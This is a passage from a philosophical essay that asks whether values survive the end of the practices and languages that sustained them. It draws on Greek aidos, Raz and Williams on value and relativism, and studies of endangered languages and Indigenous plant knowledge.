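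McDowell's argument does not exclude an outsider who can imaginatively engage with the community's outlook. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the outsiders who fail to extend a concept to new cases are those who cannot engage with that outlook even in imagination. A person must therefore grasp the point of aidos to apply it to new cases, but does not have to be Greek.

Williams's observer has a great advantage over a classicist because the people he observes are alive and can show him when he misuses their word. In *The Emotions of the Ancient Greeks*, Konstan (2006) points out that nobody can interview ancient Greeks or watch them in emotional situations. Classicists have to rely on Greek literature, which depicts shame, fear and anger at length, and on the analyses of emotion by Greek orators and philosophers.

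### What the texts can settle

These writings contain a good deal of teaching. Hector explains why he feels aidos, and Agamemnon tells Diomedes when not to act on it. Cairns breaks such scenes into "scripts", short narratives that include the conditions in which an emotion arises, how the person sees them, and what he then does. In Hector's script, a commander has lost his men through his own fault, imagines what an inferior will say, and stays outside to fight. A reader can compare many scripts to work out what stays the same when the circumstances change.

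In Homer, aidos always restrains people from something they might do. Konstan takes this from Cairns's 1993 book, which he considers the definitive study. Even Hector's aidos, which concerns a blunder he has already made, keeps him from going back through the gates. Another passage from the book, which Seba.Health reproduces, sorts the people before whom Homeric characters feel aidos into those who inspire awe, those to whom they have ties of friendship, and those who are helpless or beg for mercy. A reader who knows this much can judge scenes that Homer never composed. A soldier who hesitates to strike a kneeling prisoner is probably feeling aidos, and so is a young man who is reluctant to contradict his father's old friend.

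A harder case is a man who has to walk home naked past a group of women after robbers take his clothes. He has reason to feel aidos even though he is not at fault, as a close parallel in the *Odyssey* shows. Odysseus, shipwrecked and naked on a foreign shore, tells a princess's maids to stand further off while he washes, because he feels aidos at being naked among them. A reader who thinks of aidos as fear of what one's misdeeds will look like might misjudge the robbed man's case, but she could correct her mistake from the poem, without an ancient Greek to tell her.

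Texts a student has not yet read can thus partly replace a teacher. She could learn aidos from the *Iliad*, predict where it will come up in the *Odyssey*, and count her mistakes. Scholars test each other's claims against texts in much the same way. George Shipp argued in 1972 that another word for shame, *aiskhune*, had also taken on the meaning of aidos in classical Athens. Cairns replied that the corresponding verbs are already equivalent in some lines of Homer, centuries earlier, and Konstan thinks this rules out Shipp's account.

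### What they leave open

Specialists remain divided on other questions. Some find no difference between aidos and aiskhune in Aristotle's ethical writings. Konstan thinks that Aristotle normally used aidos only for the feeling that prevents a bad act, and aiskhune for both that feeling and regret afterwards. He cites Aristotle's remark that it is bad to feel no aidos about doing shameful things, but that this does not make it good to feel aiskhune after doing them. A few lines earlier, however, in the translation Cairns gives, Aristotle says that people feel aidos for voluntary actions and that a good man will never voluntarily do bad ones. In that passage, aidos seems to concern acts already done. Aristotle's reasons for denying that aidos is a virtue have also puzzled readers. Raymond explains that they seem to conflict with other things Aristotle says in the same work.

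Williams himself became one of the observers he had described. In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), where he says he is not primarily a classical scholar, he argued that the basic experience of shame is being seen by the wrong people in the wrong condition, and that it is connected with nakedness. Konstan doubts that nakedness was so central, since Greek men exercised naked in public. He also faults Williams for not distinguishing aidos from aiskhune. Williams could reply that *aidoia*, a Greek word for the genitals, comes from aidos. He could also cite statues of women and goddesses covering themselves, which Mancini connects with sexual shame, and Odysseus on the beach, who covers himself before Nausicaa and her companions. These examples don't settle whether nakedness was central to Greek shame, because the athletes were seen by other men and Odysseus by women.

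A living Greek might have settled only part of the matter. He could have said whether he would feel aidos on that beach, but he might have had no view on whether nakedness was the basic case, just as an English speaker can use "embarrassed" correctly without a theory of embarrassment. Some of these disputes are therefore about theory, and even the best interview would not have resolved them. But scholars can no longer ask about particular cases that nobody wrote down. There are many such cases in the lives of women and slaves, because most Greek authors whose work survives were well-off men.

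It is also hard to know whether aidos felt like one emotion or two. English speakers separate shame from respect, but the psychologist Klaus Scherer, whom Cairns quotes, suggests that they are closer than they look, because respect is a kind of advance shame that stops a person from doing what would make him ashamed. Cairns also points to the Arabic word *hasham*, which covers both shame and respect in a Bedouin society that the anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod studied. Abu-Lughod could ask her hosts what they meant by the word. Their answers can't replace Greek ones, but they show that people can live with a concept that combines shame and respect, and a reader who finds the combination baffling could start with them.

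The worst risk is an error that all the observers share, because nobody from the vanished society is left to object. For much of the twentieth century, many scholars treated shame as a primitive forerunner of guilt and described Homer's warriors as belonging to a "shame culture" that later Greeks began to outgrow. Ginzburg, in *The Bond of Shame*, cites a 1972 psychiatric article that applied the same scheme to "Arab behaviour" and notes its potentially racist overtones. Williams, Cairns and Konstan eventually challenged this view of the warriors using texts that had always been available, so the mistake was correctable but lasted for decades.

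### Could an outlook be wholly beyond interpretation?

*On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson 1974) argues against the idea that some people's concepts might be completely inaccessible to others. Davidson treated a conceptual scheme as what mutually translatable languages share, so a completely alien scheme would need a language that nobody could translate into ours. But an interpreter can recognise sounds or marks as language only if she credits the speakers with beliefs, which requires assuming that they are right about many ordinary things. If she could translate nothing, she would have no grounds for thinking that they were speaking. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes*, he concluded that no one could have grounds for saying that another people thought in completely alien terms.

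People who call a word untranslatable tend to go on to explain it. Cairns quotes the novelist Milan Kundera, who looked in vain for an equivalent of the Czech word *litost* but then described it as a torment that comes from suddenly seeing one's own misery and is followed by a desire for revenge. Similarly, classicists could not know that "shame" is a poor translation of the Greek word *aidos* unless they understood *aidos* well enough to see how the two words differ.

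Davidson's argument is effective against the idea of a total barrier to understanding, but the argument from thick concepts does not require one. A reader may follow nearly everything Hector says about walls, spears and fathers and still misjudge aidos. Even if every language is translatable in principle, the evidence for what a particular word meant may have been lost. Davidson gives us a reason to expect some understanding of any people whose speech we can recognise, but he does not say how much.

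### Paracelsus and the Azande

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking thought that a reader could translate an old text easily and still be unable to treat many of its sentences as true or false, because she has no way of arguing for or against them. His example was Paracelsus, a physician of the early sixteenth century, who recommended mercury for syphilis because the metal bears the sign of the planet Mercury, which is also the sign of the marketplace, where people catch syphilis. Hacking thought that a sentence becomes a candidate for truth only within what he called a style of reasoning, and that styles begin at particular times. The theorems of Greek geometry, in his view, likewise could not have had their sense before anyone practised geometrical proof.

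With patience, a historian can learn how Paracelsus reasoned from resemblances, and may even guess which remedy he would recommend next. She then understands him in the disengaged way, but she cannot use his reasoning to decide what to take for an illness without cutting herself off from how everyone around her thinks. Hacking's argument therefore casts doubt on engaged use but is largely compatible with an outsider's understanding.

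It is fair to call Paracelsus wrong about the claims a clinic can test, such as whether mercury cures syphilis, but no clinic can test whether the marketplace bears a planet's sign. Aidos mostly avoids this problem, because a modern reader can weigh Hector's reasons for staying outside the walls. The problem returns when a suppliant in Homer reminds his host that Zeus protects beggars and strangers. A modern reader can see why that would make a believer hesitate, but it gives her no reason to hesitate herself.

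In *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964), the British philosopher Peter Winch warned against being too quick to call people in other societies wrong. His example was the Azande of central Africa, who gave poison to a chicken and took its death or survival as the answer to a question, often about witchcraft. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard had described the practice with great sympathy but judged it mistaken by the standards of science. Winch replied that those standards belong to a different activity. To understand the oracle, an outsider has to ask what part it plays in Zande life, and may have to broaden her own idea of what makes sense. He thought she could start from the fact that people in every society are born, have sexual relations and die, and have to come to terms with this.

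Williams disagreed with part of this. He argued that magic is at least partly an idea about causes, so an outsider can judge a magical claim false even if the locals followed all their own rules in making it. He seems right about the oracle, since a Zande who asks who is bewitching his crops presumably wants the crops to recover. But Winch's advice suits aidos very well. Aidos doesn't involve predictions that could fail, and its starting points are as widespread as Winch's, since everybody has been seen in a state they wanted to hide and almost everybody has had someone else at their mercy.

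### Which grade is out of reach?

The barrier argument concerns understanding, and it has only limited force against aidos. The written record is large and full of reasons and disagreements, so a careful reader can acquire much of the understanding that Greek children got from their elders. If a virtue word survived only in two inscriptions, scholars would have no further texts on which to test their guesses about its meaning, and two incompatible guesses could both remain unrefuted forever. How much understanding can be recovered therefore depends a good deal on what people happened to write down and what happened to survive.

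The lack of teachers matters more for engaged use. People today can already use parts of aidos in this way. A director who has lost her employees' pensions may feel much as Hector did and refuse to slip away quietly. But anyone in her position would feel far less need to defer to a worse man because of his birth, and she is unlikely to feel that such deference belongs with mercy to a beggar and covering herself in front of strangers. If she tried to live by the whole concept, she would constantly meet situations that Homer does not cover, and she would need to know whether she had been right to hold back. A scholar who is unsure can wait for more evidence, but she would have to decide at once, with nobody brought up on aidos to correct her.

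## Do values stop existing when the practices behind them end?

A director who stays to face her employees, as Hector stayed to face Achilles, seems to be acting on part of a very old value, aidos. Alternatively, aidos may have ceased to exist with the Greeks who lived by it, and hers may be a new value that only resembles it. Raz would reject this second possibility because he thinks that if values end at all, they end in a very different way from how they begin.

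### How a practice starts a value

Raz's special social dependence thesis is that some values, such as the excellence of opera, exist only if there are, or once were, social practices sustaining them. His general thesis is that nearly all other values also depend on practices, if only because they depend on values of the first sort. Justice depends on practices indirectly. People can be free from injustice even where no one has a practice of justice, but Raz thinks justice matters largely because it lets them pursue friendships, professions and other things that do need practices.

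For a practice to sustain a value, he requires only that the people in it act roughly as the value requires and think it worthwhile. He doesn't require them to understand the value, because he would then have to say how well, and he doubts that taking part in a practice teaches anyone the nature of the value behind it. Because he requires so little, a society can sustain a general value it has no concept of, as people might sustain freedom by keeping up the rule of law, and later generations can reinterpret what they inherit.

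Raz uses examples from music to argue that values can begin. He points out that nobody can grasp what opera is without some idea of what makes an opera good, for instance that the words and the music should enrich each other. So whoever created the form also created its kind of excellence. He also asks whether Haydn, when he transformed the string quartet, discovered a form of excellence that had always existed unnoticed. The question is rhetorical, and it is hard to believe that Haydn did.

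Raz accepts that only people's access to the beauty of mountains depends on culture, since mountains were beautiful before anybody had the concepts to appreciate them. He denies that the same is true of operatic excellence, because people have to know something about opera, and try to make one, before there can be a good one.

### What outlasts the practice

Raz says that once values of this kind exist, they "remain in existence even if the sustaining practices die out". He thinks this is true of the excellences of Greek tragedy. Sometimes a small group of devotees sustains a value.

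He also holds that a value, once it exists, bears on everything, not just on the society that started it, which is why he rejects the label "relativist". People can build a practice around something worthless or evil, and only ordinary argument about its merits can show whether they have. So neither the existence of bushido schools nor their closing proves anything about the worth of dying for an emperor.

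This seems right about Greek tragedy, but tragedy is an easy case because we can still read some of the plays. Raz also holds that a value exists only if something could have it, and that for cultural values the sustaining practice is what makes this possible. From these two claims, we might expect the value to lapse when the practice does. He could answer that a practice creates the possibility and records preserve it, since a writer who has read enough Sophocles could presumably write another tragedy.

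That answer doesn't work for counting coups. If Lear is right, no act can now count as planting a coup-stick, however well the person holding the stick knows the rules. So either the excellence of a well-planted coup-stick no longer exists, or it still exists simply because some acts once had it. The second option fits Raz's words "or were" better, but then saying that the value still exists would mean only that people can still be right or wrong when they discuss what Crow warriors did.

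Raz's third lecture gives a stronger reason to doubt his optimism about records. He distinguishes understanding a value from knowing some facts about it, using two examples. John knows the bus timetable perfectly, and anyone can ask him which bus to take. Jane is a good judge of wine who weighs many things at once and could never write down everything that goes into her choice. Understanding a value is like Jane's skill, but it also involves imagination, feelings and readiness to act. Most of this understanding is implicit, and Raz says that passing on implicit knowledge depends on personal contact.

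If so, people who know a value only from records know it more as John knows the buses, from a timetable. Raz does not draw this conclusion, and it would be too strong as it stands, because a person can build up implicit knowledge by reading widely, as classicists have done with aidos. But that takes a large body of texts, and the fewer there are, the more even the best scholar's knowledge resembles John's.

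The third lecture also implies that some questions about a dead value have no answer. In Raz's view, a practice fixes the standard of excellence only roughly, and where participants disagree without anyone being ignorant or mistaken, there may be nothing further to find out. Two incompatible accounts can then both be correct, just as two very different performances of a Schubert sonata can be equally good. While a practice lasts, people can settle such questions by what they go on to do. For example, the early Victorian novel became the mid-Victorian novel as writers and readers changed what they expected of a good novel. After the practice ends, no one can settle them this way. Some disputes over whether nakedness was basic to Greek shame may be of this kind, in which case a newly discovered papyrus would not settle them.

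### A value that nobody remembers

Suppose the people of a remote valley had a style of singing that no outsider ever heard. They argued about performances and taught their children to do better, but they wrote nothing down. Then an epidemic killed them all, and no song or instrument survives. Does their form of excellence still exist?

Raz's remarks don't settle whether a value stops existing when the practices behind it end. He allows that people may rediscover forgotten values, so on his view being forgotten cannot by itself end a value. He also says that a value need never be lost except by accident. An epidemic is surely an accident, but he leaves unclear whether such an accident destroys the value or only every way of reaching it.

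It is hard to see what difference the answer would make. Raz says that a thing's value influences the world only through somebody recognising it, and that most values are idle if nobody can recognise them. He even admits that it is somewhat awkward to talk of values as existing at all. Suppose another people arrives at exactly the same style a thousand years later. They would have rediscovered its value if it had persisted in between, or created it again if it had lapsed. They could never find out which, and they would have the same reasons to sing well in either case.

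It would still be true that the people of the valley sang well. But that is a truth about the past, and it doesn't require anything to exist now.

The case is different if a flute survives in a museum, tuned to a scale that nobody can make sense of. Raz thinks that when a good thing exists and nobody can appreciate it, its value is unfulfilled, as with a novel that no one will ever read. He does not say this of good things that merely might have existed, such as a friendship that never came about. So the songs are simply gone, while the flute is a good thing going to waste, "rhetorically speaking", as he puts it. Whether values stop existing makes no difference to anyone's conduct, but the flute's survival gives a curator some reason to keep it dry and let people try to play it.

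Three philosophers replied to the lectures when they became a book. One of them, Korsgaard (2003), took up Kant's argument in *The Dependence of Value on Humanity* that the power to set ends is the fundamental characteristic of human beings, and concluded that humanity is the ultimate source of value. If she is right, practices have value because of people, so the epidemic removed one of the things people had made valuable but left the source of value intact wherever there were still people. Her view also makes it harder to explain how the singers' excellence could persist while no living person had it as an end.

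Raz partly agrees, since he thinks people are valuable whether or not any practice recognises it. But he also thinks the ability to value things would have little point if no practice had ever supplied much to value. For him, people and values depend on each other. I don't see that the valley case favours either philosopher, since both can say that a forgotten value that nobody appreciates does no good to anyone.

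Robert Pippin and Williams wrote the other two replies. Raz, who described the lectures as more or less his first attempt at the subject, returned in his response to the connection between social dependence and relativism. That connection matters here because Williams had long defended a kind of relativism about the past. He based it on whether anyone could still live by the value, a question Raz's theses don't address.

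### The Bronze Age chief and the samurai

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams distinguishes real from notional confrontations between outlooks. A confrontation is real if both outlooks are real options for the same group of people, and notional if people know about both but there is at least one they could not live by.

An outlook is a real option for a group if they already hold it or could go over to it. Going over means living inside the outlook in their actual historical circumstances without losing their hold on reality or deceiving themselves on a large scale. Williams set out the distinction in the 1970s in *The Truth in Relativism* (Williams, 2008). He starts from systems of belief that are each self-contained to some extent, and concedes that treating any outlook this way idealises it. In *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance*, the philosopher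 Miranda Fricker reports a further condition, that the converts must be able to look back and make sense of their decision to convert. This would presumably exclude people who were brainwashed into a new outlook.

Williams says the lives of a Bronze Age chief and a medieval samurai are not real options now. He doesn't work through the cases, but his conditions for a real option show why. A rich man could buy an island, build a timber hall, and pay people to feast there and carry bronze swords. His followers would still have passports and bank accounts, and if he claimed the right to decide their quarrels, any of them could take him to court. To think of himself as their chief, he would have to ignore all this, which fails the condition about reality, or get everyone to pretend otherwise, which fails the condition about self-deception.

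A man in Osaka who wants to live as a samurai can learn swordsmanship, read *Hagakure* and be fiercely loyal to his employer, but he can't have a lord who is entitled to his life, and his neighbours won't give him rank because of who his grandfather was. If he killed a man at a friend's command and called it service, he would know that he had committed murder under the law he lives by. He would also find it difficult to explain how he had come to believe that birth gives warriors authority over farmers, because he could reach that belief only by accepting claims he has good reason to think false.

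Williams thinks that even a small group of enthusiasts could not reproduce such lives, and that an industrial society trying to do so would need "a vast social illusion". Japan in the 1930s arguably came close to this. He adds that the barrier is often one-way, so members of a surviving traditional society may be able to adopt some version of modern life even though modern people cannot adopt theirs, however much they long to.

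Williams calls the conclusion he draws from this the relativism of distance. People can properly call an outlook good or bad, right or wrong, only when their confrontation with it is real, and they suspend judgement when it is merely notional. This suspension covers whole outlooks in societies too remote for anyone to join, and does not amount to general tolerance. If people who reject human sacrifice meet people who practise it, they may well be horrified, and Williams sees nothing confused in their horror.

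But showing that an outlook is not a real option is not enough to establish relativism about it. Nobody today could live as a convinced phlogiston theorist, yet everyone can say that the theory is false. Williams also needed his view that ethics lacks the kind of objectivity that science has. He thought social justice might be an exception to this relativism, because past ideas of justice still have some claim on modern people, who have never fully decided what to think of them.

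### Where does the line fall?

Fricker thinks Williams's conditions are so demanding that they put the line in the wrong place. Williams gives samurai, Teutonic Knights and Bronze Age chiefs as examples, and never says that the Victorians are beyond judgement. But a group of people today probably couldn't live as the Victorians did, feeling shame at a bare ankle and denying women the standing that supports a right to vote, or could do so only as cranks. Nor could a group of Western liberals sincerely adopt the moral outlook of a Yemeni village, although Williams insists that all confrontations between living cultures are real. By his own test, then, nearly all past outlooks and many present ones are out of reach.

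Her other objection is more fundamental. She doesn't see why whether we may judge an outlook should depend at all on whether we could convert to it. Someone who understands a dead society well enough to know what its members were doing seems to understand enough to think some of it cruel.

One way to rescue the distinction is to base it on whether people have to make a practical decision. They have to decide how to deal with their neighbours' customs, but they don't have to take a position on the customs of a dead society. Williams says that what matters most is whether "a question has to be resolved" about how one group or the other is going to live. On this reading, the confrontation with the Yemeni village is real because governments, aid workers and migrants have to make decisions about it, even if none of them could settle there and share its outlook.

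Fricker considers an argument of this sort and finds that it makes it harder to tell which past societies we can judge. Nobody has practical dealings with the dead, so if judgement depends on such dealings, the Victorians should be as exempt from it as the samurai. But I think the pressure to take a position on a past outlook can come from living people who want to revive part of it. A campaign to take the vote from women would force everyone to take a position on a Victorian opinion, whereas nobody is campaigning to bring back Bronze Age chiefs.

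But this defence separates the question of when judging an outlook has a point from the question of whether people can recover it, and Williams had joined the two. An outlook can put pressure on people even when they cannot live by it, as the samurai's did on Japanese conscripts once the state claimed to be restoring it. So pressure to decide may help to explain when judgement has a point, but it explains little about what people can recover. The original conditions are the right test of that, even though, as Williams allowed, an outlook can meet them to a greater or lesser degree.

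Fricker's Victorians also show that a single value can be a real option after the outlook it belonged to has stopped being one, provided that it doesn't depend on too much of the rest of that outlook. Nobody can adopt the whole Victorian outlook, but plenty of people practice Victorian thrift, which requires little more than an income and some patience. Dueling requires much more, including peers, seconds and a lenient magistrate. Williams applied his test to large outlooks, and he allowed that thinking about the samurai might inspire something useful in a modern life.

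### Existing, understood and out of reach

Raz's and Williams's accounts are compatible on most of this. If a retainer's loyalty to his lord was a real value, and not just one that people believed in, then on Raz's account it still exists and a historian may understand it thoroughly. On Williams's account, nobody can live by it. A historian may therefore recover the value by understanding it, but it remains unrecoverable as a real option.

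A person can recognise a value without being able to live by it. Raz is a pluralist, which means he thinks there are many separate values and that no single life or society could realise them all. A woman who becomes a nun, for example, gives up the goods of marriage without doubting that they are goods. Her case differs from the historian's because other people can still marry, while nobody can now live by the retainer's loyalty.

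Raz and Williams do disagree about judgement. Raz thinks people can judge a thing by the standards of its own kind and then call it good without qualification, as someone may admire a Byzantine church and a Gothic one for opposite qualities. He puts no time limit on such judgements. Williams would withhold the verdict on the samurai's outlook as a whole, though neither position makes the samurai's life any easier to lead.

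### Can a real option come back?

Williams says that an outlook might become possible for people if their situation changed, so asking whether it is a real option for them partly means asking whether their situation could change. An outlook that is out of reach in one century might therefore be within reach in another.

Queloz compares the reasons that go with a concept to a currency that can enter or leave circulation as people adopt or abandon the concept. An old currency can return, but one person cannot bring it back alone, because shopkeepers have to accept it too. Some values are out of reach mainly because too few other people take part, and a determined group may be able to fix that by moving to the same district. Others also require the world to change, and no group could restore both the buffalo herds and the intertribal wars.

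Williams thinks reflectiveness is a different kind of obstacle. "There is no route back from reflectiveness", he writes, meaning that people who have learned to question their way of life cannot deliberately unlearn it. A person can set out to reflect less, but to succeed she must forget that she set out to do so. A society can't do even that, because some members will refuse and keep reminding the others. He says attempts to go back tend to be "ludicrous on a small scale and hideous on a larger one". If contented hierarchies ever existed, part of their appeal was that nobody in them had asked the obvious questions. A government that wanted the same contentment today would have to stop people from asking them.

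I doubt that this obstacle blocks as much as Williams's phrase suggests. The congregation that arranges courtship around chastity knows how everyone else behaves, and may have thought about it more than everyone else has. Reflection closes off a value only if the value depended on people not knowing something, such as that other societies do without kings or that the king's ancestors were not gods. Hospitality does not obviously depend on ignorance of this kind.

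The obstacle could also disappear without anybody removing it. Suppose industrial society collapsed and, centuries later, small groups lived by herding and raiding under chiefs. If they still told stories about elections, their chiefs would have to explain themselves in ways a Bronze Age chief never did. If they had forgotten elections entirely, something very like the old life might be a real option again. But nobody would have recovered it, because nobody would know it had existed before.

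People who do know, and who set out to restart an old practice, face a problem that Raz describes in discussing revolutions. New forms of the good take a definite shape only after a great many repeated actions and dealings between people, and the result usually differs quite a bit from what the founders had in mind. People restoring a practice also start with a clear idea of what it should be and hardly any of its habits. They can copy the rules from a book, but they will still have to decide the cases it leaves out. After enough of those decisions, their grandchildren may be living by a value that the people described in the book would not have recognised.

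## What goes when a language dies, and what can revival bring back?

People who revive a language from old documents often have to decide for themselves how to use its words in daily life. A missionary's dictionary may give a word for "good" without showing whether a mother can use it to praise her child for eating her peas. Whatever the mother decides, the child will grow up thinking that this is how the word is used. Few people have ever been in her position, because languages are falling out of use much faster than people are reviving them.

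### How languages die

Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, counts 3,193 of 7,159 living languages (about 44%) as endangered, according to Al Jazeera's *Where are the most endangered languages in the world?* (2026). It lists another 337 as dormant, meaning they have no proficient speakers but still play some part in social life, and 454 as extinct. University of Amsterdam's *More than half of now living languages endangered* (2018) describes around 600 languages as close to extinction because only members of the grandparents' generation speak them, and only occasionally. Criado's *The collapse of the 'Tower of Babel'* (2026) reports that the last speaker of a language dies about four times a year.

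Languages sometimes disappear because their speakers are killed. More often, the speakers shift to another language, by choice or under pressure. Ethnologue's *Endangered Languages* describes parents who begin to speak only a second, more dominant language with their children. The children may understand their grandmother but answer her in the dominant language, and their own children never learn to speak her language fluently.

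People also stop using the language in particular settings, or domains, such as the market, the court and the kitchen. The Lardil people of Mornington Island in northern Australia had a ritual vocabulary called Damin, which men learned at an advanced stage of initiation. Missionaries ended initiation, so men stopped learning Damin, and it disappeared while people still spoke ordinary Lardil. A word for a kind of oath could disappear in the same way once people take their quarrels to a court that works in English.

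*Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues, 2021) rated 6,511 spoken languages on a seven-level scale of endangerment and tested 51 possible predictors, from rainfall to spending on schools. The analysis corrected for the tendency of neighbouring and related languages to be similarly endangered. Languages were at greater risk if they had few first-language speakers, were near other endangered languages, or were spoken in places with many roads or in countries where people spend more years at school. Languages that bordered many others were at less risk, so contact by itself doesn't seem to endanger a language. People may speak several languages without giving any of them up. The model accounts for 34% of the variation, and it could not include massacres or governments' removal of children from their parents.

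The projection rests on simpler reasoning, that once children stop learning a language, its future depends on how long its present speakers live. Bromham and colleagues used the number of speakers, the generations that still speak the language, and the population's age structure to estimate how many speakers would be alive in each later decade. Without intervention, they expect the rate of language loss to at least triple within 40 years, and at least 1,500 languages to be no longer spoken by the end of the century. The estimate is cautious in one way, since it assumes that languages children are learning properly now will stay safe. Bromham and colleagues also stress that their predictions "are not death knells", because parents can start passing a language on again. About a third of those 1,500 languages have little or no documentation, so they may not leave even a record of what their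 speakers valued.

### A word without an equivalent

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has argued for decades that many words people take for names of universal feelings or virtues are specific to particular languages. She thinks the English word "fair", as in "that's not fair", has no exact counterpart in other European languages, and German speakers have borrowed it. She explains the meaning of such words in short sentences, using about 65 basic words that she believes every language has, such as "good", "want" and "because".

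*Understanding Cultures Through Their Key Words* (1997) analyses Japanese words including *amae*, which it explains roughly as follows. Someone thinks about another person: when she thinks about me, she feels something good. She wants to do good things for me, and she can. When I am near her, nothing bad can happen to me. I don't have to do anything because of this. I want to be near her. The person who thinks all this feels something good.

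Each line rules out an English word that might seem to fit. "Love" leaves out the confidence of being indulged. "Trust" leaves out the wish to be close, and "dependence" leaves out the pleasure and sounds like a weakness. The line about not having to do anything distinguishes *amae* from a bargain, because the person who feels it does not expect to earn or repay the kindness. The model is a small child with its mother, but adults can feel *amae* too, and how people judge it depends on who is presuming on whom. People find it sweet in a toddler, but they may scold a grown man who does it at the office.

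The psychiatrist Takeo Doi, who made the word famous, told a story about a bilingual mother who was describing her daughter's childhood to him in English. She switched to Japanese for one sentence, to say that the girl had not done much *amaeru* (the verb). When Doi asked why, she said there was no way to say it in English.

Japanese is not endangered, so *amae* only illustrates what might be lost when a language dies. Small languages presumably have similar words, and nobody has written an analysis of most of them.

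The linguist Nicholas Evans argues more broadly in *Dying Words* (2010) that a single language may contain distinctions that no one elsewhere ever had reason to draw. In Dalabon, a language of northern Australia with very few speakers left, speakers must choose between two prefixes when they say that two people did something. They use one for pairs an even number of generations apart, such as sisters or a grandmother and her grandchild, and the other for pairs an odd number apart, such as a mother and her child. Harrison (2007) gives an example from Tuvan, a Siberian language in which the right word for "go" depends on the slope of the ground.

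The Dalabon prefixes make a speaker keep track of how everybody is related. They are not a moral vocabulary, but in a society where kinship settles who may marry whom and who must help whom, these relationships are most of what she needs to notice morally. English speakers can track kinship too, but their grammar doesn't require it.

### Counting what only one language holds

Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte of the University of Zurich have tried to measure this kind of knowledge for medicinal plants. Their 2021 study covered 3,597 plant species and 236 Indigenous languages in North America, north-western Amazonia and New Guinea, according to the University of Zurich's *Language Extinction* (2021). They counted "plant services", each a particular plant put to a particular kind of medical use. EcoWatch's *Indigenous Languages Are Going Extinct* reports that they found 12,495 of these,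 75% of which were known in only one language. Threatened languages held more than 86% of this unique knowledge in North America and Amazonia, and 31% in New Guinea, while fewer than 5% of the plants were under threat, according to Swiss Plant Science Web's *Language extinction triggers loss of unique medicinal knowledge* (2021). The knowledge will therefore probably disappear before the plants do.

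A larger study of the Amazon basin supports the general picture and shows how much such figures depend on assumptions. Cámara-Leret, Roehrdanz and Bascompte (2026), in *The forest of knowledge under global change*, estimate that losing the threatened languages would remove 26% of recorded plant knowledge. This assumes, as a worst case, that knowledge dies with its language, and the figure would rise to 61% if every report that didn't specify a language came from a threatened one. Five peoples supply nearly half of the reports, and half of the region's Indigenous groups don't appear in the literature at all. Some knowledge must therefore appear to exist in only one language because ethnobotanists asked only one people about it. The database also doesn't separate remedies people still use from those that survive only in print, so it is a much better measure of what has been recorded than of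 what people now understand or do.

*Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea* found that students' skill in their Indigenous language closely predicted how much they knew about birds and traditional uses of plants. One reason is that most local names have no established translation into English or Tok Pisin, the country's common language. But the paper also reports that such knowledge can disappear even where the language stays healthy. Boys knew more about birds than girls did, probably because they hunted more, so a boy who stops hunting will presumably lose that knowledge even if he keeps the language.

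Values are harder to count than remedies. A botanist can identify a plant and a doctor an illness without knowing the language, so researchers can agree that two peoples use the same bark for the same fever. They can't identify values from outside in this way. To decide whether two peoples' duties towards an uncle are one value or two, a researcher would first have to understand both. Even classicists, who have a whole literature to work from, still disagree about whether *aidos* felt like one emotion or two. Researchers therefore have no basis for estimating what percentage of the world's values exist in only one language.

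### Can a value do without its word?

Wierzbicka's analysis of *amae* is in English, which is a problem for the view that moral concepts die with their languages. If an English speaker can learn what the word means from half a dozen short sentences, people could still learn a language's moral vocabulary after the language disappeared, provided somebody had written the paraphrases beforehand.

People may not need the word to have the feeling, either. In 2006 the psychologists Yu Niiya, Phoebe Ellsworth and Susumu Yamaguchi gave Japanese and American participants stories in which a friend asks for an unreasonable favour. Both groups said they would feel happier and closer to the friend if he asked them than if he asked somebody else, although the Americans had no name for this.

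A paraphrase can't supply the habit of noticing. The mother of Doi's patient spoke good English and could have explained at length what such a childhood had lacked. In Japanese she could say it in passing, to a listener who would understand at once. A good paraphrase can help a stranger understand a concept, but engaged use needs other people who pick up the same cues.

People can also carry their values into a new language. For well over fifteen centuries hardly any Jews spoke Hebrew as a mother tongue, but they studied their law, argued about it and lived by it in Aramaic, Arabic, Yiddish and other languages, keeping some of the key Hebrew words. English speakers in New Zealand have adopted the Māori word *mana*, for a kind of authority and standing, because no English word means quite the same thing. The American linguist John McWhorter used to defend endangered languages by arguing that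 each contains its own view of the world. According to Humans Who Read Grammars' *Why should we care about languages that are dying?* (2014), he has since dismissed that argument and now appeals to the identity of communities and the interests of science.

McWhorter was probably right to drop the claim, at least as a general one. English is thriving, yet many of its speakers no longer make engaged use of the concept of chastity. Values can also survive the death of their speakers' language. The two losses often coincide because they have the same causes. For example, a boarding school that punishes children for speaking their language also keeps them away from the ceremonies and from the uncles who would have corrected their manners.

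The best-known sceptic is Peter Ladefoged, a phonetician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who recorded many endangered languages himself. In 1992 the journal *Language* printed a set of essays, collected by Hale (1992), on the dangers of losing linguistic diversity and the need for linguists to act. In *Another view of endangered languages*, Ladefoged (1992) praised the contributors' work but said that many responsible linguists disagreed with them. He gave the example of Tanzania, which was trying to become one nation and was spreading Swahili because it saw tribalism as a threat. He argued that a foreign linguist who campaigned for the small languages there might be doing harm.

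Ladefoged also described a speaker of Dahalo, a fast-disappearing language of Kenya, whose teenage sons understood it but spoke only Swahili. The man smiled as he said this, proud that they had been to school and knew things he didn't. Ladefoged asked what right he himself had to say the man was wrong. In *Language Endangerment*, Mufwene finds very little in the literature about what speakers lose and gain when they shift to another language, and names Ladefoged as an exception.

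Other speakers wanted their languages recorded. Alf Palmer, the last fluent speaker of Warrungu in north-eastern Australia, used to tell the linguist Tsunoda, "I'll teach you everything I know, so put it down properly." *Minority languages a cultural legacy*, a paper given in Harare in the same year as Ladefoged's reply, quotes a writer who calls language the tap root of a people's culture and says it passes traditional values from one generation to the next. Nancy Dorian, who had spent years with the last Gaelic speakers of the east Sutherland coast in Scotland, answered Ladefoged in 1993 that grandchildren often regret the loss of what their parents were glad to drop.

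Ladefoged was right that linguists had no business telling the Dahalo father how to bring up his sons. But in choosing a language for them, the father did not necessarily choose to give up whatever he valued in the old one. He may have assumed they would pick that up anyway. Dorian's point is harder to answer, because the grandchildren had no say, and by the time they want the language there may be nobody left to teach them.

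### Four revivals

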